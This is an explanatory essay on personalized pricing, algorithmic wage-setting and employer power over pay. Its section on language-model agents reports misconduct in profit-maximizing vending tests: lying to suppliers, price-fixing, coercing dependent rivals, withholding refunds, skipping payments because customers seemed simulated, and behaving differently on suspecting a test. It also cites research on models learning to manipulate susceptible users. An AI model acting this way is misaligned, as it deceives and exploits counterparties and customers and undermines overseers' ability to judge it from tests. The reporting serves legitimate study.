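| A proxy that is right 80 percent of the time | 18.75 | 16.80 | 3.69 |
| A proxy that is right 95 percent of the time | 19.74 | 16.20 | 3.91 |
| The group itself | 20 | 16 | 4.00 |
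| Each worker's answer to an earlier offer of 17 | 20 | 17 | 4.30 |

A proxy that is right 80 percent of the time gives the firm only about a quarter of the gain it would get from knowing the group itself. One weak proxy may therefore help the firm little, but a model can combine dozens of them into a strong one.

The last row shows the effect of using past acceptances. Ninety percent of group B would accept 17, against 10 percent of group A, so a worker who has accepted it is nine times as likely to be in B as in A. The firm earns most by continuing to offer 17 to workers who accepted it and offering 20 to those who refused. This earns more than knowing each worker's group would, because an answer is evidence of the worker's own reservation wage, while the group gives only an average. Offering everyone 17 to collect these answers earns 3.5, only 0.1 less than offering 18. The answers then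 add 0.7 to the profit from each later offer, provided that reservation wages stay the same.

Deleting the group column has therefore protected almost nobody in group B, since 90 percent of them are offered 17 while 90 percent of group A are offered 20. A fairness constraint requiring equal average offers to the two groups would prevent this, but the firm would need the deleted column to apply it.

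A pricing system can also use information about other people to estimate what a buyer will pay. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) models a seller that has no purchase history for a new buyer but can see what the buyer's friends paid and how often the buyer talks with them online. Since friends tend to have similar tastes, the seller can charge the new buyer more if a close friend bought at a high price.

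### Learning about one person

With repeated offers, a firm can estimate an individual's reservation wage closely. Suppose it knows only that a worker's reservation wage lies between 8 and 18, and the true figure is 11. It offers the midpoint of the range each time:

| Offer | Answer | Remaining range | Worker's gain | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Yes | 8 to 13 | 2 | 11 |
| 10.5 | No | 10.5 to 13 | 0 | 0 |
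| 11.75 | Yes | 10.5 to 11.75 | 0.75 | 12.25 |
| 11.125 | Yes | 10.5 to 11.125 | 0.125 | 12.875 |

After four offers, the remaining range is one sixteenth as wide as it was at the start. The firm has earned 36.125, more than the 32 it would have earned by paying 16 for all four tasks, even though the worker refused one offer. The worker has gained 2.875 over their reservation wage, instead of the 20 they would have gained at 16 per task, and can expect to gain about 0.125 on each later task.

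A worker's reservation wage may be higher when it rains or when a child is ill. If the search permanently rules out part of the wage range after each answer, one unusual answer would leave it in the wrong range for good. A statistical model handles this variation better because it treats each answer as uncertain evidence. But some variation can't be learned. In Dubé and Misra's model, part of what a customer would pay changes unpredictably each time, so even a long purchase history doesn't let the seller always charge the most the customer would pay.

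### Refusing on purpose

The search also relies on the worker answering honestly. Suppose the same worker refuses the first offer of 13, although it is 2 above their reservation wage. The firm now places their reservation wage between 13 and 18 and offers 15.5, then 14.25, then 13.625, and the worker accepts all three. They gain 10.375 over the four offers instead of 2.875. If the firm then stops searching, they also earn 2.50 more on every later task.

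*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) similarly shows that a buyer who lies just once to a seller using this kind of search can get prices below half of what the product is worth to them.

This is an example of the ratchet effect, in which people hold back because doing well now brings worse terms later. For instance, a regulator that raises a company's targets after a good year gives the company a reason to perform worse. The firm in our example can't avoid the problem by asking workers what they would accept, because the workers would expect it to use their answers against them. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) notes that the revelation principle fails here. Under that principle, anything a seller can achieve with some scheme, it can also achieve with one in which people report their values honestly.

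Refusing on purpose means giving up money now for better offers later, and not everyone can afford that. In the example, refusing is worthwhile unless the worker values a dollar from each task only about a third as much as a dollar from the task before. Most people are more patient than that if the next offer arrives in ten minutes. But a worker who needs the money tonight may have to accept if the next offer won't come until tomorrow, or if the platform gives refused tasks to someone else and makes the worker wait for another.

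In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) studied this question for online advertising, where the same advertiser may buy thousands of ad slots a day from one seller. They measure a buyer's patience by a "horizon", the sum of the weights the buyer puts on all the rounds. Over a long series, a buyer who values each round at 90 percent of the previous one has a horizon of 10, and at 50 percent the horizon is 2. They prove that in the worst case any pricing algorithm loses revenue at least in proportion to this horizon. If buyers don't discount the future, the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But a buyer with a short horizon is not "capable of bearing the short-term costs required to manipulate the seller."

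The advertisers are impatient because an ad loses value quickly, but being short of money would also make someone impatient. Refusing an offer to get a better one later therefore works best for people with savings or another job, who were already less exposed to bad offers.

It also requires people to know that a firm is tracking them. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) models a seller who can't commit to future prices and faces a mix of strategic buyers, who think ahead, and naive buyers, who accept any price below what the product is worth to them. With only two rounds, naive buyers can help the strategic ones. A refusal is a more believable sign that a buyer values the product less when some buyers always answer honestly, and adding a few naive buyers to a wholly strategic population reduces the seller's revenue.

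Over a long relationship, the presence of naive buyers helps the seller. Earlier theory predicted that if all buyers are strategic and fairly patient, the seller may learn nothing and give the product away. Patel and colleagues show that this outcome disappears once some buyers are naive. In a natural family of the remaining outcomes, the seller earns at least a fixed fraction of what it could earn by committing to prices in advance, even if only a tiny share of buyers are naive. The ratchet effect therefore protects buyers least when a firm has the most time to learn.

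Rawat also describes work by Liu and colleagues on buyers who can see the pricing rule and alter their data, at some effort or expense, to look less willing to pay. A seller that takes the data at face value keeps undercharging, however many customers it observes. To correct for this, the seller can set some prices at random, which gives buyers no reason to alter their data, and use the honest data to estimate how much people distort it the rest of the time. The seller then adds a markup to cancel the expected distortion. Buyers who don't alter their data pay the markup too, so other people's attempts to avoid personalized prices can raise the price for them.

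In Lin and colleagues' model, only buyers willing to pay a lot manipulate the data, by talking less online with like-minded friends. They can end up worse off than if they had behaved normally, and the seller loses only a little revenue.

### When today's offer affects tomorrow's profit

A bandit algorithm chooses offers based on immediate profit and what the system can learn from the result. That can be enough for quoting prices to new customers, but an insurer that drives away a customer at renewal also loses their future premiums. Reinforcement learning, a broader family of methods, chooses actions for their total reward over time. *Reinforcement learning for pricing strategy optimization in the insurance industry* (2019) applies it to renewal prices, where an insurer has to balance keeping customers against raising revenue. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Insurance Portfolio Pursuit*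 (2024) contrasts this work with a 2023 study by Treetanthiploet and colleagues, who used a contextual bandit for new customers.

An insurer that looks beyond the coming year can spare some customers a price increase and single out others. Suppose it earns 100 a year from each customer and could earn 150 by raising the premium. A customer who compares prices has a 90 percent chance of renewing each year at the old premium and an 80 percent chance at the new one. For a customer who never compares, the chances are 95 and 94 percent. An insurer that looks only at the coming year would raise both premiums. An insurer that considers all future years would raise the premium only for the customer who never compares, because the increase would reduce its expected profit on the first customer from 900 to 600 but raise its expected profit on the second from 1,900 to 2,350.

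*Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (2021) calculated optimal offers for three consecutive renewals of car insurance, using estimates of how customers respond to price changes. Most policies seemed underpriced. According to the study, the insurer may have been holding prices down to keep customers, or the customers may have been riskier than it thought. If they were riskier, a higher premium would only cover the insurer's costs.

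### Couriers in Hong Kong

Zhao and Li, in *Discriminatory Order Assignment and Payment Setting on Food-Delivery Platforms*, built a reinforcement-learning system to see how a profit-maximizing delivery platform might treat its workers. The system decides which courier gets each order and what to pay them, and its reward is the platform's profit. The orders come from food-delivery data in Hong Kong, but the couriers are simulated. Each courier has a reservation value (a reservation wage per unit of work). The chance that a courier accepts an order is a logistic function that rises with the pay and falls with the reservation value.

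*Algorithmic Discrimination in On-Demand Food-Delivery Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes a system that estimates each courier's reservation value, the lowest pay they will accept, without observing it directly. The system keeps two running averages for each courier, one of the pay per minute on orders they accepted and one on orders they refused. The midpoint between them is its rough estimate of the reservation value. One neural network then estimates the long-run profit from giving each order to each courier, and another sets the pay.

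The trained system treated couriers differently during peak hours:

| | Low reservation value | High reservation value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per minute | Lower | Higher |
| Length of trips | Longer | Shorter |
| Number of orders | Fewer | More |
| Earnings per hour | Higher | Lower |

Long trips bring in the most revenue, and couriers are scarce at peak times, so the system gave these trips to the people least likely to refuse them. Zhao and Li stress that nobody programmed it to do this.

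They describe the result as a hidden penalty for couriers with high reservation values, who deliver more orders but earn less. One can equally read it as a worse rate for those who depend most on the platform. The simple wage example produces the same pattern. Group B gets the lower wage but accepts twice as often, so it earns 12.8 per offer while group A earns 8. Comparing only total earnings would hide group B's lower rate. The result also complicates the advice to refuse offers on purpose, since a courier who seems choosy might get a better rate but less work.

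Real platforms may not behave like this one. The simulated couriers don't refuse orders strategically, and *Towards Fairness in Transportation Gig Markets* (Zhao, 2026) lists other limitations, including that the simulations cover only one platform and short periods, such as an hour. Zhao also notes that choosy couriers may be paid more per minute because they turn down orders that pay badly, not because the system offers them more.

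A further simulation, in which couriers could withhold their personal data, supports that explanation. Among those who withheld it, people with higher reservation values still earned more per minute, but their workloads were only slightly lower than other couriers' and their total earnings were about the same. This suggests that the personal data affected the allocation of work more than the rate of pay.

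Zhao also examined public records from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Couriers who refused more orders also received more orders, but did less work overall. This resembles the simulation, but it could happen without profiling if couriers who refuse an order are free sooner for the next one. The records don't include pay, so they can't show whether Meituan offered different couriers different rates.

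In the simulation, letting couriers withhold their data raised the platform's profit, even though a firm that can personalize pay can always choose to ignore the data. More couriers with high reservation values chose to work when they could keep their data private, so the platform completed more orders and delivered them faster. The size of this gain depends on what couriers get if they stay away, which Zhao represents as a fixed payoff in each period instead of modeling a rival platform.

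## Language-model agents told to make a profit

A pricing system fitted to past data can use only what the firm has recorded, and it needs many customers' responses to past offers before it can predict who will accept a bad deal. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work from a single message. If a customer writes that their boiler broke last night and two plumbers have already turned them down, the model can infer that they will pay more. Deleting a column from the firm's data won't hide the customer's situation, because the model has to read the message to do its job.

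Firms turn a language model into an agent by giving it a goal and tools, such as email and a bank account, and letting it act over many steps. An agent that negotiates can misstate its own alternatives to get better terms. It can also worsen the other side's alternatives, for example by becoming their only supplier. Agents tried both in tests during 2026.

### A simulated vending machine

The best-known tests come from Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run businesses. *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. Andon Labs tells the model that only its final bank balance counts. Over a simulated year, the model looks for suppliers online, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones can go out of business. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

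In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon scores each one separately. *Andon Labs*, a web page summarizing Anthropic's published safety findings, quotes instructions stating that all but the most profitable agents will be shut down.

In February 2026 Andon reported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had competed in the Arena against an older Claude, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. At one point GPT-5.2, trading as Owen, ran out of stock. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which summarizes Andon's report, Opus 4.6 reasoned, "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!" It then sold Owen goods at markups of 22 to 75 percent.

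Those markups are 18 to 43 percent of the price, which the price rule would produce for buyers with elasticities from about 5.5 down to 2.3. The luxury cars mentioned earlier had margins of around 30 percent, so the prices were unremarkable. The episode is notable because the model gave its rival's need as the reason to sell at a profit. But it is a single event, and without a matching sale to a well-stocked rival we can't tell how much of the markup came from Owen's shortage. Any wholesaler adds a margin, and goods available immediately are worth more than goods that arrive in several days.

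### Making a rival dependent

Later models did more than exploit shortages. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then tried to dictate that customer's prices by threatening to cut off its supply. Andon never tested the final version, which Anthropic expected to behave at least modestly better.

Claude Fable 5 formed a similar plan. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model's reasoning about "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain."

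Such a plan is profitable because it raises the rival's reservation price, the most it will pay. Suppose a rival sells cans of soda for $2.50 each and can buy them from a wholesaler for $1.20, including delivery. It will pay another agent at most $1.20 per can. If it loses touch with the wholesaler and comes to rely on that agent, it might pay nearly $2.50. The agent could also supply the soda cheaply on condition that the rival raises its retail price, which would send more customers to the agent's own machine. Opus 4.6 had already tried to worsen its rivals' options more crudely, by directing them to expensive suppliers and keeping its good ones secret.

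Newer models did not become steadily more ruthless. Claude Opus 4.8, which Andon tested shortly before Fable 5, had largely stopped using such tactics, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors. Ruthlessness also did not guarantee success, since Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

### Lying and price-fixing

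Much of the misconduct in these tests has little to do with anyone's need. A buyer can lie to a supplier who has plenty of other customers, and charging a desperate buyer a high price doesn't require saying anything false. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which covers the September results, treats asking for a low price as normal negotiation but inventing past prices to get one as lying. Because models often misremember prices, Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up.

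Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It had asked for a discount to $1.00 and been refused. It then lied about its outside option by telling a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Suppose a can costs the new supplier 80 cents and the two sides split the gains evenly. They would settle on about $1.08 if the supplier knew that Claude's alternative was $1.35, but on 90 cents if it believed the alternative was $1.00.

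Price-fixing harms everyone who buys from the machines, needy or not, because their best alternative to one machine is the one beside it, and a cartel makes that one equally expensive. Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Fable 5 started every cartel in its five Arena games. In one game it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization".

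The models that Andon tested later in 2026 differed in which of these things they did:

| Model | Average final balance when playing alone | Lied to suppliers | Price-fixing in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | Considered it about thirty times and refused |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | None |
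| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | None |

According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its competitors and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across its six Arena games. Refusing refunds is closer than breaking truces to exploiting a lack of alternatives, because a customer who has already paid for a faulty snack can get the money back only from the operator. But withholding a refund the operator owes is wrong regardless of the customer's alternatives.

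The most profitable model in September was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which averaged $15,515 and, according to Andon, never lied. GPT-6 Sol lied and came second. About half a dozen runs per model is too few to tell whether lying raised or lowered profits. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken Astra with $16,484.

### Models that ignored their leverage

In other experiments, language models have been surprisingly bad at using a strong bargaining position. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, the model replied that it would keep the request in mind. Employees also talked it into discounts, although they made up almost all of its customers.

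*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah et al., 2025) compared four language models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adjusted their offers to the situation, while the models tended to open at one extreme of the range both sides could accept and aim for a fixed point, whatever their leverage. More capable models did not bargain better.

Improvements in general ability may explain part of the contrast with Opus 4.6, since Project Vend used a much older Claude and models have since become far better at long tasks. But behavior shifted back and forth from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 within a few months, so general ability can't explain all of it. Training that changes how willing a model is to use its leverage probably matters too.

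Longer tasks also create more opportunities for exploitation. In a short negotiation, the experimenter fixes each side's alternatives in advance. Over a simulated year, an agent can notice that a rival's shelves are empty, learn which suppliers the rival uses and start supplying it too.

The instructions differ as well. Claude World quotes the Vending-Bench prompt as telling Opus 4.6 to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its balance. A model given those instructions, and perhaps threatened with shutdown, has more reason to exploit a bargaining advantage than one running an office shop for friendly colleagues.

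The findings may also conflict less than they seem to, because Andon searches thousands of messages for striking conduct, while bargaining studies usually report averages. If a model exploited one rival's shortage and overlooked ten others, Andon could correctly report the one case and a bargaining study could correctly report little exploitation on average. A better test would have the same model sell the same goods many times, change only whether the buyer has another supplier, and compare the prices.

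### Learning which users are susceptible

The agents in Andon's tests were given a goal in their instructions. Models can also learn from training rewards to treat some people differently from others, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking assistance. Some of these users would approve of harmful or deceptive answers.

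The models learned to give those answers. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Manipulating everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98 percent, so the model earned the highest reward by adjusting its behavior to cues in the conversation, much as a pricing system uses a proxy. The targeting also made the problem easy to miss, because a check on typical users would find almost nothing wrong.

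The researchers tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad examples. These measures helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The models were small by current standards, the users were simulated, and the reward was approval rather than money. A related problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check. The incident supports the general worry about training on approval, but it doesn't show that the model singled out susceptible people.

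A firm that trained a sales agent to maximize revenue would create a similar incentive. If a few customers accept inflated prices after a show of sympathy or a false deadline, the agent earns the most by learning to recognize those customers.

### When the model suspects a test

Models increasingly recognize that they are in a simulation. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time", and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because the customers were part of the simulation. This makes their behavior harder to interpret, because a model that believes nobody will be hurt may behave worse in a test than it would with real people.

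Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have been affected differently. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon's account of the model's year with the vending machine. The model recalled details from a paper about the benchmark, such as that every product had a set price elasticity, reference price and base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly, paying 40 percent more than others for the same goods. It finished twelfth, with $9,628. Andon thinks that caution explains only part of the poor result, and the model also had trouble keeping track of things.

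Awareness of a test could make a model either more ruthless or more timid, so we can't simply adjust the results in one direction. Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal activity to measure how often this awareness matters in its own safety tests. It appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of how the model's choices changed.

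### Simulated rivals and human customers

Even if a model believed the simulation was real, its behavior would show little about how it would treat a person in need. Owen was another language model and had no living expenses. The vending machine's ordinary customers are simulated sales that depend on factors such as price, season and weather, and the machine shows everyone the same price, so the agent cannot charge a needier customer more. Real customers can also complain publicly, sue or permanently take their business elsewhere, any of which might make exploiting them less profitable.

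Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a newer test with real buyers, in which AI agents come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. In early December 2026 the project's website showed 15 online shops with 12 sales between them, all losing money, with losses from $18 to $503. Some of the shops, such as Same Day Funeral Programs (two sales) and Translated by Tomorrow (one sale), seem to be aimed at people with urgent deadlines. Urgency can make buyers easier to overcharge, but fast service can also cost more to provide, so the choice of business alone isn't evidence of exploitation.

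These agents had to find all their customers themselves, but an established firm could give an agent thousands, along with their messages and purchase histories. Agents have also begun to act as employers. The technology podcast Latent Space has interviewed Andon's founders about Luna, an AI agent that runs a physical store with human staff.

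## How much power employers have over pay

To apply the wage rule, an employer needs to know the value of the work and the elasticity of labor supply to the firm. Economists have published well over a thousand estimates of this elasticity, and they vary widely. A study of US nurses found an elasticity of 0.1, which would make the most profitable wage a small fraction of the work's value. A study of US warehouse workers implied an elasticity of about 17, which would make it nearly the full value. Some of this variation reflects real differences between jobs, but much of it comes from differences in how the studies estimate elasticity.

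### How economists measure it

Researchers look for changes in pay that are unrelated to a job's other attractions, because simply comparing employers can be misleading. For example, if dangerous jobs pay well but still attract few applicants, the comparison would suggest that high pay puts people off.

The most reliable way to get such a change is to set pay at random. The Mexican government did this when recruiting for a regional development program, and Dal Bó and colleagues used the results to estimate an elasticity of 2.15. In their review of this literature, Caldwell and colleagues call it arguably the cleanest experiment so far. Few employers will agree to randomize pay. Local managers can also recruit harder where pay is low, which makes the elasticity look too small.

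A more common method uses payroll records to see how pay affects departures. In a firm of constant size, new hires replace the people who leave, so researchers often assume that a raise increases recruitment by the same percentage as it reduces departures. They then double the departure figure to get the full elasticity. Datta measured both effects at a large company in London, where local living-wage rules raised its pay but not that of its competitors. A 1 percent raise reduced departures by about 1.6 percent and increased recruitment by about 3 percent. The resulting elasticity was 4.6, compared with 3.2 from doubling the departure figure. Estimates from payroll records can also understate the elasticity because the most capable workers tend to have both higher pay and more offers from other firms. If they leave despite their high pay, departures seem to depend less on pay than they do.

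Researchers can also use an instrument, an outside event that changes a firm's pay without otherwise affecting people's willingness to work there. A 1990 law raised nurses' pay only at US Veterans Affairs hospitals, by amounts that varied between areas. Staiger and colleagues found that employment hardly rose, which implies an elasticity of 0.1. But if those hospitals had fixed budgets, they might not have hired more nurses however many applied. Emanuel and Harrington's study of a US warehouse company that adopted a $15 minimum wage after the pandemic implies a much higher elasticity. Doubling their departure figure of 8.7 gives about 17. An earlier raise at the same company implied about 10.

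Other instruments shift demand for what the firm sells. Kroft and colleagues compared construction firms that won government contracts with firms that lost the auctions. The winners had to grow, and how much they raised pay to do so implies an elasticity of about 4. A growing firm may also advertise its jobs more or improve working conditions, and so hire more people than the raise alone would have attracted. This makes the elasticity look too large. Kroft and colleagues looked for changes in benefits and safety and found none, but researchers can't check this in many similar studies.

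Finally, some economists estimate what an extra worker adds to a firm's revenue, compare that with pay, and use the wage rule to calculate the elasticity. Yeh and colleagues found that US manufacturing workers earned on average 65 percent of the value of their work, which implies an elasticity of about 1.9. This method assumes that firms follow the wage rule, so it can't test whether they do.

Even a perfect method would give different elasticities over different periods, because people need time to find another job. Bassier and Manning's study found an elasticity between 1 and 2 in the short run and between 4 and 6 in the long run. The long-run figure applies to a permanent pay cut, and the short-run figure to a cut that lasts a week. An employer therefore has more power over pay that changes from day to day than over a fixed salary.

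### The Mechanical Turk study

Some of the lowest estimates of labor supply elasticity come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, although one might expect workers there to move freely between thousands of jobs. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) measured the elasticity facing individual employers on the site, first from public listings and then from experiments.

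They used programs that had recorded when each batch of tasks appeared on the site and when workers had taken all of it. If pay matters a lot to workers, better-paid batches should disappear much sooner. In the raw data they lasted slightly longer, probably because they were harder or less pleasant. To correct for this, the researchers used a technique called double machine learning:

1. Split the batches into two halves.
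2. On the first half, train one model to predict pay and another to predict how long a batch lasts. Both models use everything else in the listing, such as its wording, the number of tasks and the time allowed.
3. Apply the models to the second half, and subtract each prediction from the actual figure.
4. Measure how much sooner a batch disappears when it pays more than predicted.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

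Applied to about 645,000 batches from 2014 to 2017, this method gave an elasticity of 0.08, which means that doubling the pay shortens the wait by only about 6 percent. The method can't correct for anything that workers notice but that isn't in the listing, such as an employer's reputation for rejecting good work. However, comparing only batches from the same employer gave a similar elasticity, 0.06.

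The researchers then reanalyzed five experiments that had randomized pay. Two offered people who had just finished a task more of the same work. The other three tested whether pay attracts people to a new task, which is harder to test because workers can normally see every listing. So the experimenters first posted a simple task that asked people whether they wanted to hear about future work. They randomly divided those who said yes into groups, then posted the real task so that each group saw only its own rate of pay.

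| Task | What pay affected | Pay offered | Workers | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing Adam Smith in Tagalog | Doing more of the same | 10 to 25 cents | 328 | 0.23 |
| Tagging pages of the 1850 US census | Doing more of the same | 5 to 15 cents | 5,184 | 0.05 |
| Spotting differences | Starting a task | $0.50 or $1.50 | 600 | 0.05 |
| Sorting product reviews | Starting a task | 3, 4 or 5 cents | 1,800 | 0.07 |
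| Thinking of uses for a brick | Starting a task | 0, 5 or 25 cents | 338 | 0.12 |

Several of these estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero, but they are all small. Their average, weighted by precision, is 0.14. People who worked more than 10 hours a week on the site, mainly for the money, were not much more responsive, with elasticities of 0.19 and 0.12 in the first two experiments.

With an elasticity of 0.1, the wage rule gives pay of 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent of the value of the work. A worker would get 2.18 for a task worth 24. Dube and colleagues use a formula that covers both starting a task and continuing with it, and calculate that workers receive less than 20 percent of what they produce.

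Both figures are estimates of what employers on the site keep, because nobody observed what the tasks were worth to them. The calculations assume that employers choose the most profitable pay and that the elasticity is the same at every level of pay. If the elasticity were constant, nobody would work for nothing, but in the brick experiment about 52 percent of people took the task for no pay, 58 percent for 5 cents and 69 percent for 25 cents.

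Of those three amounts, an employer would do best to pay nothing if an answer were worth less than about 45 cents, 5 cents if it were worth between 45 cents and $1.31, and 25 cents if it were worth more. The worker's share could be zero or 19 percent, depending on a value that the experiment didn't measure. Some employers also pay more than they have to. For example, the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds research, has set a minimum wage for online tasks.

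### Combining the estimates

In *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, Sokolova and Sorensen (2020) collected 1,320 estimates of the elasticity of labor supply to individual firms, from 53 studies covering 16 countries. The median was 1.7, but the middle 90 percent ranged from slightly below zero to 31.

Much of this range comes from how researchers calculated the elasticity. Most estimated how the number of workers responds to pay. Their median elasticity was 1.4, which implies pay of 58 percent of value. Others estimated how pay changes with the number of workers, then inverted the result. Their median implies an elasticity of about 14, with pay only 7 percent below value. One likely reason for the gap is that some firms become more popular with workers for reasons that don't appear in the data. Such a firm can grow without raising pay, so its elasticity seems very high. Inverting a number close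 to zero can also give absurd results, including one estimate of 999.9 with a standard error of 6,666.6.

Publication bias distorts the estimates in the same direction. A negative elasticity would mean that lower pay attracts workers, so researchers who find one tend to suspect a mistake and try something else. But if the true elasticity is small, chance should produce some negative estimates, and leaving them out raises the average. Among studies that did the calculation the first way, Sokolova and Sorensen estimate that negative results were over 20 times less likely to appear than positive, statistically significant ones. One correction for this reduces the average to 0.16.

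Their preferred figures are much higher, between 5.7 and 7.2, which imply markdowns of 12 to 15 percent of value. They got these by predicting what an ideal study would find, with a large and recent dataset, many citations, no publication bias and a place in a leading journal. In their main model, dropping the leading-journal condition lowers the prediction from 7.1 to about 3.6 and raises the markdown from 12 to 22 percent. Leading journals may publish better studies, or they may just favor higher estimates. Even with that condition, the 95 percent confidence interval around 7.1 is wide, corresponding to markdowns between 7 and 36 percent.

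In May 2026, Caldwell and colleagues updated the list to 73 studies and took one central estimate from each. The median was 1.9, and half the studies fell between 1.2 and 3.7. The table shows the main methods, with the pay that the wage rule gives at each median:

| Method | Studies | Mean | Median | Pay as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized pay | 7 | 1.96 | 2.13 | 68% |
| Outside events that changed pay | 16 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 59% |
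| Outside events that changed demand | 9 | 4.14 | 3.87 | 79% |
| Value of an extra worker | 6 | 3.02 | 2.23 | 69% |
| No experiment or outside event | 26 | 1.67 | 1.48 | 60% |

The first two methods need the fewest assumptions and point to an elasticity of about 2, but they mostly measure responses over short periods. Bassier and Manning found that the long-run elasticity is about three times as high. If they are right, a short-run elasticity of 2 would become 6 in the long run, close to Sokolova and Sorensen's figures, and the two reviews would differ less than they seem to. Mechanical Turk would then be an extreme case, and its 9 percent would be a poor guide to ordinary jobs.

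### Who has the poorer options

An average elasticity can hide large differences between workers. In experiments with Uber, Caldwell and Oehlsen offered drivers 10 to 50 percent more per trip for a week. Drivers who could also work for Lyft, Uber's main US rival, responded significantly more. *Labor Market Power with Worker and Firm Heterogeneity* (Berger, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that differences between workers account for 78 percent of the variable part of elasticities and markdowns. It also attributes 89 percent of the difference in markdowns between large and small firms to differences in who they employ.

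It is hard to measure people's alternatives directly, because researchers rarely see the jobs that someone could have taken. Caldwell and Danieli (2022), in *Outside Options in the Labor Market*, infer them from where similar people work. If people with the same training, age, sex and home district work in many kinds of jobs, each of them probably has many options. If nearly all of them do one kind of job in one town, each probably has few. For each group of similar workers, the index is

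**options = −sum over job types of p × log(p/q)**

where p is the share of the group in a type of job and q is that type's share of all jobs. The highest possible value is zero, for a group spread across jobs in the same way as the whole workforce. Suppose there are four equally common types of job. A group found equally in all four scores 0, a group found equally in two scores −0.69, and a group confined to one scores −1.39.

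Caldwell and Danieli calculated the index for workers in German employment records. To find how outside options affect pay, they compared people in the same industry who lived in different regions and so had alternatives in different industries. When an industry grows nationally, people who live near its employers gain options for reasons unrelated to their productivity. Having 10 percent more options raised wages by about 1.7 percent.

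Women had fewer options than men, which lowered their pay by about 4 percentage points and accounted for roughly 20 percent of the gender pay gap. For immigrants, the effect was about 2 points, or 28 percent of their smaller pay gap with German citizens. The difference in options between women and men disappeared when Caldwell and Danieli simulated a labor market in which everyone found it equally hard to commute or move.

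The index can't distinguish a mother who must collect a child at four o'clock from someone who dislikes trains. The employer has the same leverage over both, but the moral argument for treating them alike is weaker. These results also don't require employers to have singled anyone out. In the underlying model, competing employers pay each worker just enough to keep them from leaving, so people with fewer other options earn less.

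Most direct estimates find a lower elasticity for women than for men. Sokolova and Sorensen predict 6.0 for women and 8.3 for men, or markdowns of 14.3 and 10.7 percent, though the difference isn't statistically significant. Sharma found a wider gap in the Brazilian textile industry after the end of an international trade agreement hurt some firms more than others, with elasticities of about 1.2 for women and 2.7 for men. Under the wage rule, a woman would then earn 55 percent of the value of her work and a man 73 percent, so she would earn a quarter less than a man whose work was worth the same. Sharma attributes the pay gap created by employers' power to working conditions, because the firms offered too little of what women valued in a job.

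Women who receive better offers may also gain less from them than men do. Fredriksson, Gülümser and Hensvik (2025), in *Outside Job Opportunities and the Gender Gap in Pay*, found that outside options affect men's and women's wages differently, and that this contributes to the pay gap. In their model, women's wages may respond less because women want different things from a job, or because they are less likely to use an outside offer to renegotiate their pay.

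### Workers who misjudge their options

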